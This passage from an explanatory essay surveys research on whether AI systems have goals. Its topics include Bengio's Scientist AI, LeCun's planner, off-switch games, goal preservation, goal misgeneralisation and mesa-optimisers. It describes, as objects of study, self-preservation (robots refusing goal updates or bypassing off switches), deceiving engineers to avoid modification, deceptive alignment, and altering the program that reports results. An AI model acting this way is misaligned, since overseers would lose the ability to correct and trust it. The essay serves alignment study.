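Before any training, we group all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were 10⁻³⁰ and C were a million, the risk would be at most 10⁻²⁴.

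Those figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured R or C for a real network. The bound is little more than a multiplication, so the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that both numbers are small. The case for a small R is fairly persuasive, but C is less certain. Gradient descent might favour networks with goals for reasons unrelated to rewards for harm, perhaps because a network that searches among options predicts better. Bengio and colleagues reply that even a network like this would have to keep up a consistent pattern of false safety judgements, which would raise its training error or show up in its explanations. They concede that a network might have beliefs it can't express in words, which its explanations would not reveal.

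By late 2026, LawZero's published work on Scientist AI consisted mainly of a design and this safety argument. The July paper specifies what rewriting the training data must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, only proposes experiments to test the assumptions. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November. Until then, it is hard to say whether a Scientist AI would predict as well as an ordinary language model.

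### A planner with guardrails

LeCun calls his alternative *objective-driven AI*. He described its parts in a 2022 position paper, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. In a later talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that learn how the world works from sensory input, have a consistent memory and plan actions to fulfil an objective. He doesn't expect language models to become such systems. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience there that the models' skill with language fools people into thinking the models are smart.

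The architecture works roughly like this:

1. A perception module turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world.
2. A *world model* predicts the state that each possible action would lead to. LeCun would train it largely on video and have it predict an abstract summary of what happens next, because predicting every pixel is hopeless.
3. *Cost modules* give each predicted state a number, which is higher for worse states. One cost represents the current task and others represent guardrails. A trained *critic* estimates costs that lie further ahead than the system plans.
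4. A planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. The system carries out the first action or two, looks again and makes a new plan.

If s_t is the predicted state at step t, a_t is the action and F is the world model, the planner chooses its actions to minimise:

Σ_t [ C_task(s_t) + C_guard(s_t) ], where s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)

Suppose the warehouse robot's planner gives each move a penalty of 1, and a guardrail adds 1,000 for driving into a square where someone is standing. When a person stands in the top corridor, the short route has a total penalty of 1,008 and the long one 12, so the robot goes the long way. When the person leaves, the short route's total falls to 8 and the robot takes it. The robot needs no retraining and no examples of people in corridors. LeCun thinks this is safer than training a language model to behave well, because the planner applies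 the guardrail to every plan it evaluates, including those for situations nobody anticipated.

But the guardrail can only be as good as the costs and the world model. If the world model misses a person behind a crate, a plan that hits them will have a low cost. If the designer sets the cost of a failed delivery at 5,000 and people are blocking both routes, the lowest-cost plan is to run someone over. The designer could avoid this by forbidding such plans outright, and LeCun's post does refer to constraints that the system must obey. Someone still has to define harm precisely enough for a computer to check. A strong planner will also tend to find any low-cost plan that the designers forgot to forbid, like the cleaning robot's plan to bring in dirt so that it can remove it.

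The two designs are more alike than one would expect from the argument between LeCun and Bengio. LeCun's world model is itself a predictor with no goal about the world, and Bengio's scaffold could contain a planner.

| | Scientist AI | Objective-driven AI |
|---|---|---|
| What designers fix in advance | The dataset, the prior and the limit on harm | The guardrail costs |
| What changes with each task | The question | The task cost |
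| How the system judges harm | By the probability the predictor gives it | By a cost function |
| Where a goal about the world is located | In the scaffold, if someone adds one | In the cost modules |

Even LeCun's system needn't have a fixed goal. Its guardrails stay the same, but the outcome it works towards changes whenever someone gives it a new task cost. But it can't do anything without a task cost, whereas Bengio's predictor can answer questions without one.

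### Tools, agents and services

This dispute is older than language models. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's institute for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. Karnofsky suggested a *tool AI*, which would work out the action that best achieves some aim and show people that action without carrying it out. His example was Google Maps, which finds a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it.

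The writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay that people would turn such tools into agents. A system that has to wait for a person to approve each step is slower and more expensive than one that acts by itself, so competition favours the agent. Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to collect and which calculations to run can learn more than one that takes whatever it is given.

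In a 2019 report, the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler proposed an alternative called *comprehensive AI services*, in which many systems would each do a limited job, such as translating a text, designing a chip or developing another service. Together they could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could, even though none would have a long-term goal of its own.

Gwern was right that the market would favour agents. Companies turned language models into agents, and even LawZero is researching agents built on its predictor. Drexler was right that most systems would do limited tasks, but he expected many specialised services, whereas companies now use one general model.

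### Forecasts that make themselves true

A more technical objection to pure predictors is that a prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this week. If it publishes 10%, depositors stay calm and the true probability is 10%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the true probability is 99%. Either forecast would be accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the system should publish.

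The problem gets worse if training continues after the forecasts are published. By the measure of error used for language models, the calm forecast has an average error of 0.33 and the alarming one 0.06, because the alarming forecast makes a bank run nearly certain and therefore easier to predict. Training that rewarded accuracy after publication would therefore favour a predictor that caused bank runs. A training objective that looks harmless could thus produce a goal about the world.

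Bengio's rule about training removes this reward, because the network is never trained on errors from after publication. He would also rule out training that lets a predictor lower its expected future errors by anticipating how people will react to a biased answer.

This still leaves two accurate forecasts of the bank's failure, 10% and 99%. Bengio and colleagues have the system treat publication as an action whose effects it can predict. The system separately estimates how likely the bank is to fail if it publishes 10% and if it publishes 99%, and each case has one correct answer. The scaffold can then choose between the consistent forecasts by a written rule that people can inspect, such as picking the safer one. Sometimes no forecast is consistent. If any forecast of a traffic jam above 50% empties the road and any lower one fills it, every forecast will be wrong, and the scaffold can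 only publish one with the smallest possible error.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that this moves the choice between forecasts from the predictor to the scaffold. That seems right, and a rule that picks the safer forecast is a preference about what happens to the bank. A system could avoid having such a preference by publishing both figures or neither. But if it must publish a single figure that people will act on, the preference should be in code that people can read rather than inside a neural network.

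### Choosing what to find out

Scientists also decide what to study, and a pure predictor has no basis for choosing one experiment over another. Bengio accepts this and models his system on a theorist who explains existing data but plans no experiments, although people could later use its predictions to plan some. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an earlier version of the design, in which the system's only "actions" are to calculate probable answers to questions.

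A scaffold could do the planning. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Experiment A will give a positive result if one theory is true and a negative result if the other is. Experiment B will give a positive result 60% of the time under one theory and 40% under the other. The predictor can supply these probabilities. The scaffold can then calculate that A would provide one bit of information about which theory is true and B only about 0.03 bits, so the scaffold should choose A.

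Such a scaffold has a goal, which is to gain information. The designer wrote this goal and can limit it, but it isn't automatically safe. The most informative experiment might be dangerous, or might use up resources that people need, so the guardrail has to check experiments too.

The Explainer makes choices too, since it selects which hypotheses the predictor should consider. Training shapes these choices only by how well the hypotheses explain existing data, so making them gives the system no reason to prefer one future to another.

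Gwern's point about learning is harder to answer. LawZero says its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the predictor accurate also makes deception unlikely. But this argument is about a predictor trained on data someone else collected. It doesn't show that such a predictor could keep up with agents that run their own experiments and choose their own data.

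### A predictor in a loop

If software asked a predictor every hour for the most profitable action and carried out the answer, the combined system would have a goal, even if the predictor, like Christiano's question-answering system, had none. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to the predictor and explicitly exclude agents that people build on top of it, as well as deliberate misuse. Their design makes the goal easier to find and change, but it can't prevent someone from writing a bad goal into the surrounding software or removing the guardrail.

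A good goal in the scaffold isn't enough either, because an honest prediction that a plan will work doesn't make the plan safe. The guardrail has to detect the harm, and people first have to decide what counts as harm, which Bengio thinks they should do democratically. He also thinks agents may learn to exploit weaknesses in the guardrail, so developers will have to design the agents to prevent this.

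Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, people can trust any answer the predictor gives with high confidence. It may still answer "I don't know" to questions it could have worked out. This may be enough for a guardrail, because the scaffold can block any action unless the predictor predicts with high confidence that the risk is low.

LawZero intends to use the predictor first to check the actions of other companies' AI agents. The predictor only has to estimate how likely those actions are to cause harm, so it doesn't need to choose any actions itself. But the agents it checks will still have whatever goals they acquired in training.

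## Must a system's goal stay fixed?

If an agent has picked up a bad goal in training, the obvious remedy is to change the goal. A capable agent would try to prevent this, according to one of the oldest arguments about AI risk. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made much the same prediction and called the tendency *goal-content integrity*.

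### Why a system might protect its goal

Suppose the warehouse robot wants to deliver as many parcels as possible. It delivers 100 a day, and the warehouse closes in ten days. On the first evening, an engineer offers it an update that would make it want to tidy shelves instead. If it refuses, it will deliver 1,000 parcels in all, and if it accepts, the total will stay at 100. A robot that compares these totals will refuse because refusing gets more parcels delivered. It doesn't need an instinct for self-preservation or a special fondness for its goal.

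The argument has three premises:

1. The goal concerns future outcomes. A robot that cared only about today's parcels would have nothing to lose from an update in the evening. Bostrom also restricts the argument to *final* goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, since any sensible system drops subgoals when it learns something new.
2. The system can foresee the change and how it would behave afterwards.
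3. The system judges that future by the goal it has now, and gives no weight to the goal it would have by then.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that the second and third premises are essential. They compared three kinds of agent, each able to rewrite itself at any time.

| Agent | Which goal it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how a change would affect its behaviour? | What it does |
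|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Avoids harmful changes and resists other people's |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Is indifferent, so may change itself by accident |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | No, though the result is the same if it does | Gives itself a goal that is always satisfied |

The ignorant robot expects to deliver 1,000 parcels whether or not it accepts the update, so it has no reason to refuse. The hedonistic robot would eagerly accept an update that gave every possible day the maximum score. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 permanently. A hedonistic agent uses the bug and stops trying to win at chess. A realistic agent doesn't use it, because its future self would then play badly.

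Hibbard (2011) had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* that a realistic agent won't change its utility function, but he assumed that it would rewrite itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their realistic agent may rewrite itself any number of times, for instance to run faster, but its actions will always serve its original goal as well as if it had never changed.

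These theorems apply to perfect optimisers that can predict exactly how each change would affect them. Real systems may fall well short of that, and language-model agents sometimes drift from a goal without anyone trying to change it. The theorems also don't cover every kind of cheating. For example, a realistic chess agent won't alter its own goal, but it might still alter the program that reports who won.

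Even an ideal agent sometimes has reason to change its goal. Bostrom mentions agents that make themselves value keeping promises so that others will trust them enough to trade. An agent might also want to become more compassionate, or to delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a 2008 lecture published the next year, Omohundro adds that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge and show it to rivals to deter attacks. A system with gaps in its preferences might have no preference between its old goal and a new one.

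People change their final goals too. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Some philosophers think the argument fails even for a perfectly rational agent. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can abandon its goal without ever being irrational, because at no point does it fail to take the means to its ends. While it has the goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it. After it abandons the goal, not achieving it is no longer a failure by the agent's own standards.

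One of their critics replied with a simplified version of an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that she'll lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she no longer cares about the wall. The critic argues that Marian was irrational on the first day, when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it.

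Southan and colleagues anticipated this. They accept that giving up a means to one's goal is normally irrational, but make an exception when the means is the goal itself. It's hard to see what justifies the exception. If Marian wants the wall to be blue, her wish concerns the wall, which will be the same colour whatever she wants on Wednesday. She could let the goal go if she wanted only to avoid failing at whatever goals she has at the time, but that is a different and rather odd wish.

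The dispute is therefore about the third premise. Southan and colleagues are right that "this agent is rational and has a goal" doesn't imply that the agent judges its future by its present goal, unless we include that in what we mean by having a goal. Most of their critics do include it. For someone building a system, the calculation it performs matters more than this definition. In the online discussion of the paper, one author agreed that preserving a goal usually makes success more likely, and that AI systems might preserve their goals for other reasons, such as developers building them to resemble people.

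### Destinations as inputs

In some designs, the goal is an input, like the robot's current position. A *goal-conditioned policy* chooses an action *a* using a goal *g* as well as a state *s*:

π(a | s, g)

The warehouse robot's lookup table had 17 entries, but a table that covers every destination in the maze needs 18 × 17, or 306. A neural network can replace the table and generalise to pairs of squares that were not in its training data.

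To train such a network, designers pick a random destination for each trip, feed it to the network along with the robot's position, and give a reward when the two match. At first the robot nearly always misses, but a technique called *hindsight experience replay* lets the network learn from these failures. If the robot was heading for B but ended up in the bottom right-hand corner, the training program stores the trip a second time with the corner as its destination, so this copy counts as a success. The network can therefore learn a good deal about reaching places before the robot ever reaches its assigned destination.

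After training, a new input can change the robot's destination without any change to the weights. Nothing in the network has to favour B over any other square. If anything stays fixed, it is the relation between the input and the behaviour, which an observer might describe as a constant goal of going to whichever square the input specifies.

This doesn't automatically make the robot indifferent to changes of destination. Suppose that during training a dispatcher sometimes radios a new destination in the middle of a trip. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching the old destination, and one corner of the warehouse has no radio signal, training will favour routes through that corner, and the robot would learn to behave like a realistic agent. If it is rewarded for reaching whichever destination is current, training may instead favour anything that makes the dispatcher choose easy destinations,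 which is closer to the hedonistic agent. Designers can avoid both problems by having training treat the trip as over when the new destination arrives, so that no later reward affects how it judges the earlier moves. So whether a system protects a goal that comes from outside depends on how its designers score changes of goal during training.

### A machine that doesn't know what people want

A goal-conditioned policy follows its instruction literally, even if the person who gave it left out something important. Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook whose definition of agents appeared earlier, proposed that machines should instead be uncertain about what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles for such a machine. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information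 about them is human behaviour. Researchers model this as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine receive the same payoff but only the person knows what it depends on.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a very small game of this kind to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can describe the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

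Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it acts at once, the plan is worth on average:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If the robot waits, a person who knows what they want will allow the plan when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, so the robot leaves its off switch alone. The person's decision is valuable because it gives the robot information. If someone switched the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2, or 1, compared with 2 for acting, and the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

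Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in this game never loses by deferring to a rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. But the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting has an expected value of 9.8 and deferring 9.9.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting in the 60/40 example is worth:

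0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. For the robot that is 99% sure, the limit is 1%. With these payoffs, the robot should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Sometimes that is what we'd want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that wrongly thinks it understands people better than they understand themselves will treat adults the same way.

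Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want isn't much use to them. A robot might also disable its switch, find out what people want in some other way, and then decide what to do. Finally, the game assumes that asking does no harm. If interrupting the person lowers the value of the outcome by more than 4 in the first example, the robot should go ahead without asking.

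### When the robot has seen something the person hasn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an assistant helps someone delete files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has received is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

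| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so they agree. The average payoff is 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking, since the worst that can happen is a loss of 1, and asking only about modern code. This gives:

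(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75

So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person whose preferences it fully shares. In this example, the assistant could avoid the problem by telling the person which code it has. The person could then make every decision, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies, such as giving the person more information or letting the two exchange short messages, make the assistant defer less in some games. This is a serious limitation because an AI system that has read a million documents can't pass on everything it has seen.

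An assistance game still has a fixed goal, which is to satisfy the person's preferences. Only the machine's estimate of those preferences changes, and this solves a problem that Everitt and colleagues found in other designs. A realistic agent that learned what people want by replacing its utility function would have a reason to stop learning, because the next function would be worse by the standards of the present one. A machine in an assistance game has no such reason, since better information helps it achieve the goal it already has.

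By the same argument, though, the system has a reason to protect that goal. If its designers defined "human preferences" badly, perhaps by leaving out some of the people affected, it might resist a correction. It would count its designers' wish to correct it as evidence about what people want, but only to the extent that its faulty definition allowed.

### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study evolutionary algorithms, removed the goal from a different place, the search for a solution. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved neural networks to steer simulated robots through mazes. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm tests a population of networks, keeps those whose robots finish closest to the exit, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats the process. This works badly in a *deceptive* maze, where the spots nearest the exit in a straight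 line are in dead ends and the real route first leads away from the exit. The algorithm keeps networks that steer robots into the dead ends and discards any that start out in the right direction.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the exit and rewards robots for finishing somewhere new. The novelty of a robot's finishing point *x* is its average distance from the *k* nearest points where other robots, past or present, have finished:

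novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, xᵢ)

If *k* is 3 and the nearest finishing points are 1, 2 and 6 metres away, the robot scores their average, 3. The hundredth robot to finish in the same dead end scores almost nothing. Once many robots have finished in the easy places, a robot can score well only by reaching a harder one, and eventually one reaches the exit.

On the harder of their two main mazes, the results were:

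| What the algorithm rewarded | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Finishing close to the exit | 3 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 4 |
| Finishing somewhere new | 39 |

In this maze, selecting robots by how close they got to the exit worked no better than selecting them at random. This is good evidence that a search can solve a problem without measuring progress towards the solution, and that measuring progress can do harm.

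Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment is weaker evidence that problem-solving can do without goals. Novelty is itself an objective, because the algorithm computes a number and favours the networks that score highest. Lehman and Stanley also had to check whether any robot had reached the exit, because the algorithm scored a robot there no higher than one in any other equally new place. They also chose to compare robots by where they finished, which helps a lot in a maze. If they had compared them by how often they turned left, the search could have kept finding new patterns of turns without leaving the first corridor. When they opened the outer wall, so that robots could wander into endless empty space, novelty search rarely found the exit.

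The training objective was novelty, but the evolved networks don't seek it. A successful one steers a robot through the maze, and may do so every time it is run. The people running the experiment wanted a robot to reach the exit, but a network that steered one there may have contained neither that goal nor the goal of novelty.

### Promoting mathematics mathematically

In all these designs, somebody still supplies an outcome or a score. Peli Grietzer goes further in the essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), arguing that rational people don't have final goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't have them either. On this view, people act rationally when they fit their actions to *practices*, such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice includes activities, the habits and resources they need, and standards for judging them. Doing a practice well tends to sustain and improve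 it.

Mathematics is the main example. The mathematician Terence Tao has written that good mathematics takes many forms, such as elegant proofs, strong theorems and clear explanations, but that the best work also belongs to a larger story and leads to more good work of many kinds. Grietzer thinks that mathematicians try to do excellent mathematics now, and do not treat each proof as a means to maximising the total amount of good mathematics. They rarely have to choose between doing excellent mathematics and promoting it, because excellent mathematics tends to produce more of it.

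Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing mathematics, and a kind person promotes kindness by being kind. The formula rules out some very effective methods. Scientists who cared only about spreading the truth might bribe people, threaten them and fake data to spread what they believed to be true. Scientists who promote science scientifically publish their evidence and let others check it, which also protects science from those who are sincerely wrong.

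For virtues such as honesty, Grietzer suggests a decision rule. The agent gives each possible action a score for how honest it is, up to some limit, and a second score for how much honesty it will lead to later, up to a lower limit. It then picks the action with the highest total. Say the limits are 10 and 3:

| Action | Honesty now | Future honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a blunt, honest answer | 9 | 1 | 10 |
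| Give a slightly less complete answer that encourages the other person to be honest too | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Tell a lie that will lead to a million honest conversations | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent accepts being slightly less honest now if that makes it much more honest later, but no amount of future honesty can outweigh an outright lie.

This agent is less free of goals than the essay's opening suggests, because its second score concerns future outcomes. Grietzer concedes in a note that one can still describe the agent as maximising expected utility, with an unnatural-looking utility function. But that utility depends mainly on what the agent is doing, and only to a limited extent on what happens later.

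### Would such an agent be safer?

That difference weakens a system's reason to protect its goals. Suppose an AI system wants to be as transparent as possible over its whole lifetime. If engineers plan an update that might make it less transparent, it has a reason to deceive them today so that it can be transparent for years afterwards. A flat rule against deception would prevent this, but many researchers expect capable systems to find ways around such rules. Under Grietzer's rule, a transparent agent could argue openly against the update, but it would lose far more by deceiving the engineers than it could gain.

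Grietzer also claims that such agents are less likely to be taken over by their own parts. Suppose a government that wants to promote democracy sets up a secret police force to hunt down democracy's enemies, and raises its budget whenever it reports finding some. The force may grow until it becomes the main threat to democracy. A government that used only democratic means to promote democracy would never have set it up, because it would hold its departments to the same standard. By analogy, an AI system that applied one standard to all its subroutines would be less likely to develop a subroutine with a different aim from its own.

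Both arguments assume that the agent's standards cover every dangerous action. An AI mathematician has no mathematical reason to threaten anyone, but it needs computers. Grietzer asks whether it is still doing mathematics when it opens a programming tool, searches the web or strips the Earth to build more hardware. An AI marriage counsellor on Mars might also strip the Earth for hardware to counsel one couple better. Grietzer answers that general virtues such as kindness and honesty have to govern every practice. A single virtue isn't enough, since an agent could be completely honest while locking the engineers out of the building. The essay doesn't settle how virtues combine when they conflict.

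### From intelligence to action

Critics object that virtues supply no general way of turning intelligence into action. A system with a goal can simply predict the result of each possible action and choose the action with the best result, so its choices improve as its predictions improve. A virtue such as loyalty seems to come with no such method. A programmer could list the situations in which a friend might need help and write a response to each. This would be fairly safe, because each response is separate and the programmer can add exceptions anywhere, but the list would have the same weaknesses as the lookup table.

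Defenders reply that virtuous people also think about consequences. Aristotle counted practical wisdom among the virtues, and it includes knowing what an action will lead to. The critics accept this, but point out that the agent still needs a rule for choosing based on its predictions.

Grietzer's scoring rule seems to be a counterexample to the strongest version of the objection. But the rule works only if something can rate the honesty or kindness of any action in any situation, and producing those ratings is nearly all of the difficulty. Grietzer suggests using a language model as the judge, training an agent on its ratings, and then building a better judge from the trained agent, with human experts checking that each judge improves on the last. An agent that searches hard for highly rated actions may still find some that the judge rates too highly. People have made similar mistakes, taking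 courage to the point of recklessness and humility to the point of self-punishment.

Some virtues are nevertheless easier to specify as ways of acting than as outcomes. Suppose a robot logs the temperature in a cold store and has written down 4 degrees when the room is at 6. If its goal is for the log to match the temperature, it can succeed by cooling the room to 4. If instead its practice is to write down what the thermometer shows, it will correct the log.

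It is also unclear whether developers could train a system to be kind in the way they intend. Some critics say that anyone who could do that could probably also train it to want the right outcomes, which would make training for virtues unnecessary. Supporters think virtues are an easier target, since people have some idea how to raise a kind child and much less idea how to write down everything that matters. Neither side has much evidence yet. The answer depends on what training produces in a network, which may be neither the virtue nor the goal its designers intended.

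## Does gradient descent produce systems with goals?

Two networks that behave identically on the training data get the same score, even if they work differently inside. So if a warehouse robot's parcel is always in the same corner during training, the robot may learn either to go to the parcel or just to go to that corner. Which one it learns depends on factors other than the score, such as which is easier to reach in small steps from its starting weights.

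*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what it optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone chose its shape for that purpose, but the cap doesn't look for ways to keep the water in. A trained network could be like the bottle cap, or it could pursue an outcome, which may or may not be the one its designers intended.

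### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the network still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

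This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues an outcome that coincided with the intended one only during training. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for exactly that, so the reward wasn't at fault. The agent also kept its skills. Langosco and colleagues think this is more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do much more damage than a clumsy one.

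An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it by chance, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the coin slightly more often than that. It may have been somewhat attracted to the coin, but *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, offers a more mundane explanation. Its agent beat a baseline by 3.63%, possibly just because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck.

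"Go right" and "go to the wall" fit the training levels equally well, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out which the agent had learned. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. But the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin. The same reward had therefore produced different substitutes for the coin in two parts of the system, which makes it awkward to talk about a single learned goal.

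Other games gave similar results. One network, trained to reach a yellow line in a maze, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another was rewarded for opening chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The small OpenAI model in the text mazes had a similar tendency to go after keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are simpler or come up more often. An agent has to find a key before it can open a chest, so going after keys gives it something to learn from sooner.

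The CoinRun agent may only have a habit of pressing "right", which it seems generous to call a goal. Besides a low score, Langosco and colleagues' definition requires that the agent's behaviour fit the "agent" explanation of Orseau and colleagues better than the "device" explanation. Langosco and colleagues tested this on artificial routes through a small grid, where a lower number means a better prediction. A policy that kept going to the goal's old position scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, so it counts as having a goal. One that had memorised a single path and otherwise wandered scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so it doesn't. They didn't do the calculation for CoinRun, where it would be far too slow.

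The problem is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level would go for coins wherever they were placed. The follow-up had some success with an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward there. But to add varied examples, designers need to know which two things their training data fail to separate. Identifying them is easy with a coin and a wall, but much harder with a network trained on a large part of the internet.

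### When training produces a search

Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate a *learned optimiser*, or mesa-optimiser, which is what worried Hubinger and colleagues. A learned optimiser is a trained network that searches among options, such as possible plans, for those that score well by some internal criterion. It would be like the warehouse planner, except that its search and criterion would come from training rather than from a programmer.

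A network that learns to search can use any criterion that did well in training. Suppose a network learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It might search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and nobody could tell which until it was tested in a maze with a blue door.

Their main reason for expecting learned optimisers is that a search can cope with situations that training never covered. They illustrate this with a small model. Suppose a network faces N mazes, each of which needs a completely different route. Training can build habits for each maze, or it can build a search procedure that works out the route on the spot. We can measure the effort in bits, where one bit cuts the remaining options in half. If training has P bits to spend, and a procedure that does x bits of searching costs f(x) bits to build, the total effort that goes into each maze is:

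(P − f(x)) / N + x

Say that P is 1,000 and that every bit of searching costs ten bits to build:

| Number of mazes | Everything spent on habits (x = 0) | Everything spent on search (x = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 bits per maze | 100 bits per maze |
| 100 | 10 bits per maze | 100 bits per maze |

Training has to divide the habits among the mazes, but one search procedure works in all of them. With these figures, training gets better results from building search than from adding habits when there are more than ten mazes. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is probably that no habit helps in more than one maze, since "don't drive into walls" helps in all of them.

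Conditions other than varied tasks can also favour search. A single long maze might be enough if training favours short programs, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than a long list of turns. Training a network to predict people may also help to produce a learned optimiser. People choose actions to get what they want, and a network that models this well has most of what it needs to choose actions that way itself. A large network with some form of memory is more likely to develop a learned optimiser than a small one without memory.

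Some conditions favour systems that don't search. A penalty on running time favours habits, which are quicker than searching. Simple tasks such as noughts and crosses don't need a search. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, each of which normally has to improve the score. Half a search procedure may be useless, so training might never produce a whole one.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that most networks were more likely to learn habits than to become optimisers, because developers used far more computing power to train a network than to run it. Present-day language models meet more of the conditions they thought would favour a learned optimiser. These models do a very wide variety of tasks, learn from human writing, and often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them time and a kind of memory. This makes a learned optimiser more plausible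 than it was in CoinRun, but only research on the networks' internals can show whether training has produced one.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a learned optimiser understands its training objective but pursues it only as a means to some other goal. Such a system would score well for as long as it thought this useful, so its score wouldn't reveal the problem. Hubinger nevertheless judged most of the language models of the time to be pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), though the title shows that he didn't expect this to continue by itself.

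### Does training make a system want reward?

If training rewards a system millions of times, it is natural to suppose that the system ends up wanting reward. Alex Turner argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), at a time when several prominent writers seemed to think it true by definition. His argument starts from what a reward does to a network. In the simplest methods, the update after an action is roughly:

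θ ← θ + η R ∇log π(a | s)

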